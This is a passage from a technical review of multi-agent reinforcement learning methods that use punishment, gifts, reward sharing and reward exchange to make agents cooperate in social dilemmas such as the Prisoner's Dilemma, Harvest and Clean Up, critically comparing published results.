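Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, make punishment profitable by giving the fine to the punisher. At each step, agents meet in random pairs, and each one chooses a move of its own and a move to penalise. If its partner makes the penalised move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. The agent makes both choices before it sees its partner's move, so it has to guess what the partner will do, but there is no penalty for guessing wrong.

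Independent Q-learners with this option reached full cooperation in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 players, more than 90 per cent cooperated, whereas cooperation without fines was low and unstable. The fines in these larger games far exceeded the cost of contributing. In the 64-player game, contributing cost a player about 1, and the fine was 160 in the run that Schmid and colleagues examine most closely.

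In that run, about 50 of the 64 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. About ten cooperated and penalised cooperation, and four defected and penalised cooperation. A cooperator was therefore fined in about 22 per cent of encounters, while one that switched to defecting would have been fined in about 78 per cent, which was easily enough to deter defection.

But an agent in the majority would have earned about 140 more per step by penalising cooperation instead of defection. With 60 cooperators and four defectors, an agent collects a fine in about 6 per cent of encounters if it penalises defection and about 94 per cent if it penalises cooperation. If many agents had switched, cooperating would have become the riskier choice.

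In their own analysis of the two-player game, Schmid and colleagues likewise found that the strategies can replace one another in cycles and that none is a stable equilibrium. They suggest that the learners settle on cooperation because exploration declines over time. Most agents defect at first, so agents first learn to penalise defection, and they may stop exploring before they discover that penalising cooperation has become more profitable. Dasgupta and Musolesi avoided this problem by rewarding agents only for punishing defectors, which requires someone to define defection.

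### A formula that decides when to punish

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) introduced Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. Under this method, punishers get no reward for punishing and are not told which actions count as defection. In the main experiments, a punisher loses as much as its target does, and this 1-to-1 ratio is much less favourable to the punisher than the 3-to-1 ratio in the running example.

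Each agent first trains a neural network called a **defection predictor**. Despite its name, it doesn't forecast what another agent will do. It gives each action available to that agent a probability, which is higher the more the action would hurt the predictor's owner. It trains to maximise

−(own reward) + β × (entropy of the probabilities)

The first part shifts probability towards the most harmful action. The entropy part rewards spreading probability across actions. The best output gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−r/β), where r is the reward the owner receives if the other agent takes that action. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets 2 if its partner cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. With β = 1, the predictor would give cooperating a probability of 0.12 and defecting 0.88.

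An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which here is one half. The test is relative, so whenever another agent's actions differ in how they affect the owner, at least one counts as a defection, however slight the harm.

The fine is then graded, with the most harmful action receiving the full fine and any other defection receiving a fraction equal to its probability divided by the highest probability. Tang and colleagues tested this in a public goods game that also allowed two small partial contributions. Contributing nothing received the full fine, the partial contributions received 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution received none.

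Finally, the **probability of punishing** falls when punishment doesn't work. The agent divides time into windows and records how often the other agent defects in each. A window counts as a failure if defections are not negligible and either have not fallen since the previous window or remain close to their earlier average. The first two windows never count as failures. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows that failed.

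Against an agent that always defects, every window from window 2 onwards is a failure. The probability of punishment is still 1 in window 2, then 1/2 in window 3, 1/3 in window 4 and 1/10 in window 11, so the punisher gradually stops wasting reward on an agent that doesn't respond.

### How large does the fine have to be?

Tang and colleagues derive the necessary fine for a five-player public goods game. Each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 3 and splits them equally, so a player that contributes 1 gets 0.6 back and is 0.4 worse off.

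Now suppose every player fines every defector δ. A player that keeps its unit pays four fines, so contributing is better by

0.6 − 1 + 4δ

This is positive when δ is above 0.1. A learner that follows the gradient of its expected reward will then contribute more and more often, whatever the others do.

The reward a player loses by punishing cancels out of the result because the loss is the same whether or not the player contributes. This holds only because the player can't choose to stop punishing. If it could, it would avoid that loss whenever someone else defected, and the usual second-order free-rider problem would return. The fine would have to exceed 0.2 if only two players still punished a defector, and 0.4 if only one did.

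In simulations, a fine of at least 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost to punishers tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only when punishers paid 0.4 or less. This differs from the derivation by Tang and colleagues, which predicts that a fine of 0.2 is enough whatever punishers pay, though they regard the results as highly consistent with it. They suggest that when the fine is small, a high cost to punishers makes cooperation harder to learn. One possible reason is that the amount punishers pay depends on how often others happen to defect, which makes the benefit of contributing harder to detect.

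The falling probability could also give persistent defectors an advantage that the derivation leaves out. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7 in this game, so four certain fines take 2.8 from a defector that gains only 0.4. Once each player punishes with a probability below one-seventh, the expected fines total less than 0.4. Against a player that always defects, this happens from window 9 onwards, and that player then gains by defecting. An ordinary learner may never discover this, because it would first have to incur heavy fines. Tang and colleagues tested fixed opponents and ordinary learners, but none designed to keep defecting until punishment becomes unlikely.

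### Four simulated worlds

The method was also tested in four simulated worlds, each with a different size of fine. The last column of the table shows how many agents must impose a full fine to make defecting unprofitable, based on the stated rewards.

| Game | Agents | Gain from defecting | Full fine | Punishers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Coin Game | 2 | 1, for a coin in the partner's colour | 1.1 | 1 |
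| Snowdrift | 4 | 4, saved by letting another agent clear the snow | 2.1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1, for a hare | 0.4 | 3 |
| Foraging | 12 | 1, for a forbidden berry worth 4 instead of 3 | 0.7 | 2 |

In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 points. In the stag hunt, at least two agents must join to catch a stag, which brings 10 points to share. The foraging game is based on Köster and colleagues' berry world, but it becomes a social dilemma here because eating a forbidden berry permanently reduces the value of everyone's ordinary berries from 3 to 1.

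Agents using the method avoided each other's coins, cleared the snow, hunted stags and left the forbidden berries alone. Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured the collective reward.

| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
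| Foraging | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

The gain depended on agents knowing which actions to punish. With an untrained predictor, they fined one another for arbitrary actions, and the gain disappeared. In the stag hunt, they earned almost nothing, even though a single hare is worth 1, so the fines may have discouraged hunting altogether.

The falling probability of punishment made a difference of less than 0.2 per cent in every game. In self-play, agents soon stop defecting, so there is little left to punish and no reason for the probability to fall. It mattered against opponents that always defected, because an agent without it kept losing reward by punishing them to no effect. The falling probability, which makes the punishment "adaptive", therefore protects the punisher but contributes almost nothing to cooperation among learners.

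These comparisons count only the rewards from the game itself. They exclude the fines and the reward that punishers gave up to impose them, so they don't show how much reward the agents lost while learning to cooperate. Vinitsky and colleagues did include the penalties that agents received.

### Does it need no assumptions about the environment?

Tang and colleagues say that their method, unlike earlier ones, does not rely on environmental assumptions. They criticise methods that need a reputation system and call it "clearly unrealistic" for punishers to gain from punishing. Their method needs no reputation system, and its punishers do not gain from punishing. Its agents also learn for themselves which actions are harmful, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi defined defection in advance and Vinitsky and colleagues coloured agents according to their past actions.

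However, the method also assumes that agents can fine anyone they see and that their predictors have information about what the others are doing. The designers must also know the gain from defecting in each game, because they set the fine to offset it. In the stag hunt, for example, fines of 0.4 from all three other agents add up to 1.2, just above the value of a hare. Three fines of 0.3 would not have been enough.

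The larger assumption is that agents will punish at all. The predictor and the formula determine when an agent punishes and how much, while the learned policy controls only its moves in the game. Punishing lowers the reward the policy trains on, but the policy can't avoid that loss by declining to punish. This resembles the metanorm in Yaman and colleagues' model, except that here the agents judge harm for themselves instead of following a shared matrix.

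Tang and colleagues' definition of defection may also limit where the method works. The predictor's objective, as they write it, depends on the reward its owner receives at the same step, but in Clean Up and Harvest most of the harm comes much later. They did not test the method in either environment, and they acknowledge that the environments they used were fairly simple.

### Comparing the methods

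The same experiments are a rare direct comparison of punishment methods, with five runs for each. Ordinary policy-gradient learners that could punish did not learn to use punishment well and stayed in the dilemma, which agrees with Dasgupta and Musolesi's result under Scheme 1. D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others, was the closest competitor in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game, but it did worse than the ordinary learners in Foraging.

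Schmid and colleagues' method, which Tang and colleagues call LPOLA, also did worse than ordinary learners in the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and Foraging. Tang and colleagues attribute this to pseudo-rewards for punishing, which they say distracted agents from the game. In the original method, however, the punisher's reward is a real transfer from the target. The original results come from two-move games, where penalising a move means penalising either cooperation or defection. In a simulated world, most actions are steps in some direction, so an agent could collect fines by guessing another agent's next step, without discouraging defection.

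Another baseline, "RL Punish", raises doubts about the comparison. It has one network for moving and another for punishing, and by Tang and colleagues' description both train to maximise the collective reward. That objective removes the dilemma, yet these agents still took each other's coins, while Lerer and Peysakhovich's players learned not to when trained on the same objective. Either the description is incomplete or this baseline was poorly trained. If it was poorly trained, the other baselines may have been too.

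In Tang and colleagues' Coin Game experiment with the baseline labelled "CNM", both agents ended up punishing every action and neither learned to collect coins. CNM usually stands for Classifier Norm Model, and their description of punishment based on group consensus and encouraged by pseudo-rewards fits that model. But they cite Yaman and colleagues' study of sanctioning matrices, which has no pseudo-rewards, so it is unclear which method they ran. If it was the Classifier Norm Model, the failure is plausible, because its classifiers can come close to labelling everyone as punishable. The Coin Game would also be hard for this model because there are only two agents to learn from and no colour change to show who has just taken the wrong coin.

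## Agents that give or exchange reward

Agents can reward one another for cooperating instead of fining one another for defecting. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, so a gift of slightly more than 1 each time it cooperates removes its reason to defect, as would a fine of the same size that was certain to be imposed. Its partner still benefits after giving the gift, because the cooperation is worth 2 to it. However, agents have to keep giving for as long as they want cooperation to last, whereas they no longer have to impose fines once everyone cooperates. In larger groups, giving also runs into the second-order free-rider problem.

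Methods for giving reward differ in who gives up reward, whether a gift transfers reward between agents or adds new reward to the game, and what agents have to reveal about themselves.

### Gifts in Harvest

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten deep Q-learners in Harvest a gifting beam alongside the usual time-out beam. Firing it sends out a reward of 1, which the other agents in range share equally. They compared three ways of paying for this:

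- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1, so the group's total reward stays the same.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode, which it cannot keep for itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent can give away 1 for every two apples it collects.

Under either budget, the giver loses no reward, and its gifts add to the total reward. In every version, agents can't tell one another apart or see who gave what.

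Without gifts, the agents went through the collapse that Perolat and colleagues had described. Harvests fell between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and recovered once the agents tagged one another often enough to keep their numbers down. Agents with budgets had a collapse just as deep and long. Zero-sum agents had only a small dip and reached their final harvest at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

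Giving faded almost to nothing in every version, so this result did not come from agents learning to reward one another for restraint. Lupu and Precup attribute it mainly to exploration. Early in training, agents often act at random, and a zero-sum agent loses 1 whenever it makes a random gift with someone in range. It can avoid this loss by using the time-out beam to tag whoever is in front of it. Zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim the beam before apples became scarce. For most of the time that the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more agents in time-out.

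Lupu and Precup also suspect that gifts encouraged restraint for a while. When they retested saved copies of the agents with both beams switched off, zero-sum agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. But agents with budgets, who could also reward restraint and lost nothing by doing so, showed no such effect. Lupu and Precup suggest that these agents got too little feedback to learn how the gifting beam worked. A simpler possibility is that the restraint came mostly from the giver's loss rather than the recipient's gain. One could test this by adding an action that takes 1 from the agent's reward when others are near but gives them nothing.

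### Gifts and equilibria

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that no agent gives zero-sum gifts in equilibrium if the game is played only once. Whatever the others do, an agent that gives away g ends up with g less than if it had made the same move and given nothing. The possibility of gifts therefore doesn't change the game's pure-strategy equilibria, and mutual defection remains the only one in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof doesn't extend to repeated games, where an agent could make its cooperation depend on receiving gifts.

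Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learners reach when a game has several. Wang and colleagues studied this mainly in a Stag Hunt. Two agents get 2 each if both hunt, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets r, which was −2, −6 or −10. Hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the other agent hunts more than 75, 87.5 or about 92 per cent of the time, respectively, so learners that start at random usually end up foraging. The table shows how often deep Q-learners reached the hunting equilibrium in 1,024 runs when they could give gifts of 10.

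| Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| r = −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| r = −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| r = −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| r = −6, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| r = −6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| r = −6, ten rounds in a row | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped where hunting alone was dangerous, but about four in five runs still ended with the agents foraging. At r = −2, gifts slightly reduced hunting, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder.

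Wang and colleagues also calculated each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. They assumed that each agent follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. Gifts enlarged the basin of the hunting equilibrium, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

Their explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky. With r = −6, a gift of 10 raises a lone hunter's payoff from −6 to 4. But the recipient gets the gift whatever it does, so a forager's payoff also rises, from 1 to 11, and foraging is still better by 7. In the gradient equations, the received gift cancels out, and only the giver's loss affects learning. This loss drives agents away from the two actions that include a gift. As they abandon these actions, each agent's existing preference between plain hunting and plain foraging grows stronger. An agent that starts out inclined to hunt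 can therefore settle on hunting before the danger of hunting alone discourages it.

If this is right, destroying 10 would enlarge the basin just as much as giving it away, which fits the doubts about gifts in Harvest. The Q-learners may be different because they update only the estimate for the action they took, so a gift that happens to arrive during a hunt can temporarily raise their estimate for hunting.

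### Paying for what another agent will learn

An ordinary learner is unlikely to discover that giving reward is worthwhile. It loses the reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, and reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), a method in which an agent calculates how the rewards it gives will change what others learn.

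Besides its policy, each LIO agent has an incentive function. This is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and everyone else's actions, and outputs a payment to each of the other agents. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
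4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase the reward it got from the environment in the new episode, minus α times the payments it made in the first one.

Let η be the settings of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ the settings of recipient j's policy after its update, and Jᵢ the environmental reward that agent i earns in the new episode. Leaving the cost of payments aside, step 4 follows the chain rule:

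dJᵢ/dη = Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dη) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ)

The first factor is how much a change in the payments would have changed the recipient's update. Agent i computes it by differentiating through the recipient's learning step. A policy-gradient update makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, which includes the payments. The second factor is how much a change in the recipient's policy affects agent i's own reward.

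In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient might cooperate half the time, with its probability of cooperating given by a logistic function of one parameter, θ. If the giver gives it x for cooperating, the gradient of the recipient's expected reward with respect to θ is 0.25(x − 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each unit added to x therefore adds 0.025 to θ, which is the first factor. Each unit of θ raises the probability of cooperation by about 0.25, and cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, so the second factor is about 0.5. An extra unit of reward for cooperating therefore brings the giver about 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 more in the next round.

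That unit would cost the giver 0.5 on average, since the recipient cooperates half the time. The giver therefore raises its payment only if α is below 0.025. The calculation compares the benefit of a single learning step with the whole payment, so LIO can learn to pay only if α heavily discounts the cost. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) set α to 0.001 when they tested LIO in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*.

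The reward an agent gives to others lowers the score of its incentive function, but not the reward from which its policy learns. The recipient gets the given reward on top of its own, so total reward is not conserved.

LIO also needs a lot of information about the recipient. In its basic form, it uses the recipient's policy parameters and gradients. A decentralised version replaces these with a model of the recipient. To build this model, the LIO agent has to see or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and assume that the recipient learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent needs this information anyway to set sensible incentives.

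"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" proves that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they use exact gradients. The paper also introduces Escape Room, a game in which an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while enough other agents pull a lever. Any other move loses an agent 1. In the two-agent version, the best total is 9, when one agent gets 10 for leaving and the other gets −1 for pulling the lever. Each agent would rather be the one to leave, and ordinary learners never earned a positive reward. If the other agent gives it a reward of more than 1, an agent does better by pulling the lever than by standing still, and LIO agents consistently reached the best outcome.

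LIO also did better than LOLA, the method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, even when LOLA agents could give rewards. LOLA agents also anticipate how an opponent will learn, but they influence that learning through their own actions, so they may have to change how they play. In Clean Up, a LIO agent can harvest apples and reward another agent for cleaning, and LIO agents found a near-optimal division of labour.

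### Splitting an agent's own reward

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO changes the original game by creating reward. In their method, LASE, each agent divides the reward it has just earned between itself and the others. Whatever it gives away is deducted from its own reward, so the total stays the same.

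How much agent i gives agent j depends on how much j's last action helped i, compared with what i expected:

share = (value of j's action − expected value) / ((N − 1) × (best value − worst value))

N is the number of agents, and the best and worst values are those of the most and least helpful actions that j could have taken. If the result is negative, j gets nothing.

Suppose an agent cooperates in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, counts only the immediate payoff, and expects its partner to cooperate half the time. Its expected payoff is 1. If the partner does cooperate, the agent gives away (2 − 1)/2, or half, of its reward. If it had expected cooperation 90 per cent of the time, it would give away only (2 − 1.8)/2, or a tenth. LASE therefore gives away the most for surprising help and very little for help it expects. Kong and colleagues compare this to the particular pleasure people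 feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. This pattern may also explain why two LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma levelled off at about 93 per cent cooperation.

A LASE agent needs access to other agents' actions, but not to their rewards, observations or policies. One of its networks estimates what another agent sees, and a second uses that estimate to predict what that agent will do.

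In a four-agent version of Clean Up, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned no reward from the environment. The others gave it part of their reward from harvesting, which narrowed the gap in reward between them and the cleaner. In another test, Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent among three ordinary learners, and its gifts led one of them to take up cleaning. When they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total reward, that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. LASE also gave more to an agent that always cleaned than to one that always harvested.

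Kong and colleagues found that LIO did poorly in all four of their simulated worlds, including Clean Up. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' result, but Kong and colleagues removed the cleaning beam, so agents had to walk up to the waste. They also note that LIO's designers have to set the scale of the rewards agents give each other separately for each world. LIO's failure may reflect poor settings as much as a weakness in the method.

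### How much reward agents have to share

Agents could instead agree before a game to share a fixed proportion of their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperation dominant, meaning it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do.

Suppose each agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 1 more and keeps s of it. Its partner earns 2 less, so the agent receives 2(1 − s) less from its partner. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

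2(1 − s) ≥ s

which means that s can be at most two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds the agent is indifferent, and at any lower share cooperation is strictly better. If each agent keeps 60 per cent, for example, the payoffs after sharing are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1.2 |
| Defect | 1.8 | 1 |

When both cooperate, each gives away 0.8 and receives 0.8, so sharing leaves neither worse off. But both agents have to share. If only one gives away 40 per cent, its partner still gains by defecting, because it earns 1 more and loses only 0.8 in transfers.

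In larger groups, the result depends on whom each agent's cooperation helps. Suppose an agent still gives up 1 to provide a total benefit of 2, but the benefit is split equally among all the others. With n agents, each can then keep at most 2/(n + 1) of its reward, or 18 per cent with ten agents and about 2 per cent with a hundred. Each agent gains very little from any one cooperator, so it has little reason to reward that cooperator unless it gives away nearly all its reward.

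If the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour, every agent can keep two-thirds of its reward, however large the ring is, and give the other third to the agent whose cooperation it depends on. Willis and colleagues also consider a circle in which every agent affects every other, but the effect halves with each step of distance. As this circle grows, the share that agents can keep falls towards one-third, and each agent needs to give only to its two nearest neighbours. An agent's two neighbours give it enough reason to cooperate, so agents farther away benefit from its cooperation without giving it any reward.

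For games without such a regular structure, Willis and colleagues use linear programming to find the matrix of shares that maximises the smallest share any agent keeps, provided that no agent can gain by defecting against any combination of the others' moves. In one irregular three-player game, agents could keep 49 per cent under the best matrix but only 36 per cent if they all had to share equally with everyone. The number of combinations doubles with each extra player, so the calculation soon becomes impractical. It took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for 17, and a game with 30 players has about 30 billion payoffs.

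This method conserves reward, and every agent gives some away. The shares stay the same whatever agents do, unlike the transfers in a sanctioning matrix, which depend on agents' roles. But the method requires knowing the full table of payoffs in advance, which rules out environments such as Harvest. The agents also have to value the reward equally and be able to make a binding agreement, and they would presumably have to disclose what they earned so that others could check their transfers.

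An agent might also refuse to sign the agreement. In the game of Chicken, an agent earns a reward of 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, so an agent that is confident its opponent will cooperate does better without the agreement.

In D3C, a method by Gemp and colleagues, the agents learn a matrix of this kind while they play. (Gemp and colleagues describe this as sharing losses rather than rewards.) Training aims to reduce the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total reward to the total in the worst equilibrium. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio is 4/2 = 2, and it falls to 1 once mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Willis and colleagues point out that D3C also tries to keep transfers small, so it may not reach the best total. Even if every remaining equilibrium is good, agents can fail to coordinate on the same one.

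### Fixed tokens and changing rewards

A payment has to be the right size for the game. This matters for MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), in which agents exchange tokens with a fixed value x. According to Altmann and colleagues, two cooperators gain 2x each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator loses x while the cooperator gains x. The running Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes

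| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2x | x |
| Defect | 3 − x | 1 |

Against a cooperator, x = 1/3 is enough to make cooperation as good as defection, but against a defector x has to be at least 1. In a mixed pair, the cooperator's token comes out of the defector's reward, while the tokens that two cooperators receive are new reward.

If the game's rewards become ten times as large and the token stays at 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 22 for cooperating and 29 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. The agents face the same dilemma on a larger scale, but the token is now too small to make cooperating the better choice. Rewards could change like this if demand rose, a sensor wore out, or designers moved a system from simulation to the real world.

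### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) to adjust automatically. Its agents exchange differences between their rewards, so the payments grow and shrink with the rewards themselves. At each time step:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour replies with a difference: its own average reward so far in this stage of training, minus the reward in the request.
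3. The agent that sent the request adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward.

Suppose one agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector gets 3 and sends a request. The cooperator has been averaging 0, so it replies with 0 − 3 = −3. The defector ends up with 3 − 3 = 0 and the cooperator with 0 + 3 = 3, so they have swapped payoffs. When both agents do the same thing, their rewards are equal, the differences are zero and nothing changes. The table becomes

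| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now better by 2 whatever the partner does. Swapping the two unequal payoffs makes cooperation dominant in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoff for exploiting a partner is higher than the payoff for mutual defection, and the payoff for mutual cooperation is higher than the payoff for being exploited. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant, does not change the order of the payoffs.

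The swap is complete only once the averages have settled. In general, the defector ends up with its victim's average reward. If the victim had been cooperating and averaging 2, its reply is 2 − 3 = −1, and the defector gets 2, the same as it would have got by cooperating. An isolated defection therefore brings no gain and almost no penalty. The penalty grows as repeated defection lowers the victim's average. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that agents would respond to sustained exploitation rather than a single unlucky step.

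The exchange keeps total reward the same with two agents but not in larger groups, because each agent uses only the lowest difference. If one defector exploits two cooperators, the defector loses 3 once, but each cooperator gains 3.

### How the methods coped

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO, Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, and ordinary policy-gradient learners. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12, running each method 20 times. While rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the Coin Game and Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead of MATE in the four-agent Coin Game and slightly behind it in Harvest.

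They then changed every agent's rewards in the same way during training, using four different schedules.

| Change in rewards | Effect on DRIVE | Effect on MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth to 5 times their size | little or none | less cooperation, except in Harvest |
| Decay to about 2% of their size | little or none | less cooperation |
| Growth in steps from 10 to 13 times their size | little or none | less cooperation |
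| Repeated swings that fade out | brief dips, then recovery | less cooperation, no recovery from dips |

MATE sometimes did worse than the ordinary learners. LIO stayed cooperative in the four-agent Coin Game but lost much of its cooperation elsewhere because, although it learns how much reward to give, its designers still fix the maximum. The envious agents never did better than ordinary learners in the Coin Game. Ordinary learners were unaffected because all the methods rescaled their returns before each update, but they were less cooperative than DRIVE.

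Altmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma test put MATE at a disadvantage when rewards grew, because they used a token of 1, the smallest that supports cooperation at the original rewards. A token of 5 would have been large enough throughout the steady growth. But MATE also failed when rewards shrank, even though a token of 1 was then more than large enough. Tokens much larger than the game's own rewards may make it harder for agents to learn anything else.

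DRIVE's advantage also depends on all agents' rewards changing together. If a faulty sensor doubled the rewards of only one of two cooperators, that agent would appear to be exploiting the other, and the exchange would penalise it. The same could happen to agents that do different jobs. In Clean Up, a harvester that ate an apple near a full-time cleaner would send a request of 1 and get a reply of −1. The cleaner would gain the apple's full reward, leaving the harvester no reason to harvest. Altmann and colleagues did not test DRIVE in Clean Up.

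### Agents that don't report honestly

DRIVE requires agents to send their latest reward to their neighbours and to reveal their average reward through their replies. Learning from public sanctions was meant to avoid such disclosures. Agents must also report truthfully and apply the resulting change to their own reward.

A selfish agent would do neither. If a defector never sends a request, no agent calculates a penalty for it, and in the running example it keeps its full payoff of 3. Altmann and colleagues concede in an appendix that neither DRIVE nor any other method based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. They argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in the running example it would get only 2 by cooperating.

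An agent could also gain by lying in its replies. A neighbour that understates its average by 5 lowers the requester's reward by 5 and, when there are only two agents, raises its own by the same amount. Larger groups cope better with silence, because one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that sends requests. They are no better protected against exaggeration, because each agent acts on the lowest reply it receives, which can come from a single dishonest neighbour.

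## How people and language models respond to reputation and sanctions

The learners described so far started out acting more or less at random and learned their behaviour from reward. People come to a game with habits and feelings about fairness, and language models start with what they learned from text and later training. In social dilemmas like those the learners faced, people contribute more when others can see what they do, and many punish free-riders at a loss to themselves. The language models studied so far use sanctions differently, and some contribute less when sanctions are available.

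### People and agents in Clean Up

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, and players earned half a penny per point. In seven episodes, players were identifiable because each had a different colour, and a row of bars showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other seven they were anonymous, so the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own bar.

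The researchers also trained two populations of 120 agents, one for each condition, with a pseudo-reward for reputation:

pseudo-reward = −α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it)

On average, α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so an agent loses about 15 times as much for cleaning below the average as for cleaning above it by the same amount. McKee and colleagues interpret the α term as an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the β term as an aversion to being exploited.

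If nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and nobody loses anything, so the formula doesn't reward cleaning as such. Its effect comes from penalising agents much more heavily for falling below the average than for exceeding it. When one agent in a group of five happens to clean, each of the other four falls below the average by only a quarter of the amount by which the cleaner exceeds it, but loses nearly four times as much. This pushes the group towards more cleaning.

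In a later paper on the same experiment, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the pseudo-reward as a nudge that helps agents discover cleaning, and say it is small compared with the reward from apples once training has finished. But by the printed formulas, if one agent has just cleaned for five steps and the others haven't cleaned recently, each of the others loses about 2.5 per step, while a typical agent eats only 0.12 apples per step. Unless the formulas leave out some scaling, the pseudo-reward is much stronger than the paper describes.

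The results per group and episode were as follows.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Total score | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People played longer episodes than agents, with apples that grew faster and a river that could hold more pollution before the apples stopped growing, so only the direction of the differences is comparable. All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents, but the effect on people was much smaller. Being identifiable raised people's total score by 25 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for agents. Anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85 per cent as much as identifiable ones, although Hughes, Zhu and colleagues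 write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation.

The evidence that people took turns is also weak. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate strictly. If each trip fell to one of the five players at random, the score would be about 0.59. The agents' score of 0.75 is clearly higher than that, but people's score of 0.62 is only slightly higher, and its small rise from 0.58 could simply mean that players shared the trips more evenly.

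The designers also built in much of the agents' response to anonymity. They simulated anonymity by hiding the cleaning done by any agent more than nine squares away, which distorts the average used to calculate the pseudo-reward. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that other motives would not reproduce the effect of anonymity because they don't depend on who did what. One example is an aversion to earning more than the others, which led agents to cooperate in Clean Up in the 2018 study that also introduced the envious agents. But the reputation formula doesn't depend on who did what either, since it uses only the group's average. Agents with this aversion might also cooperate less if they could not see what distant players had earned, but Hughes, Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

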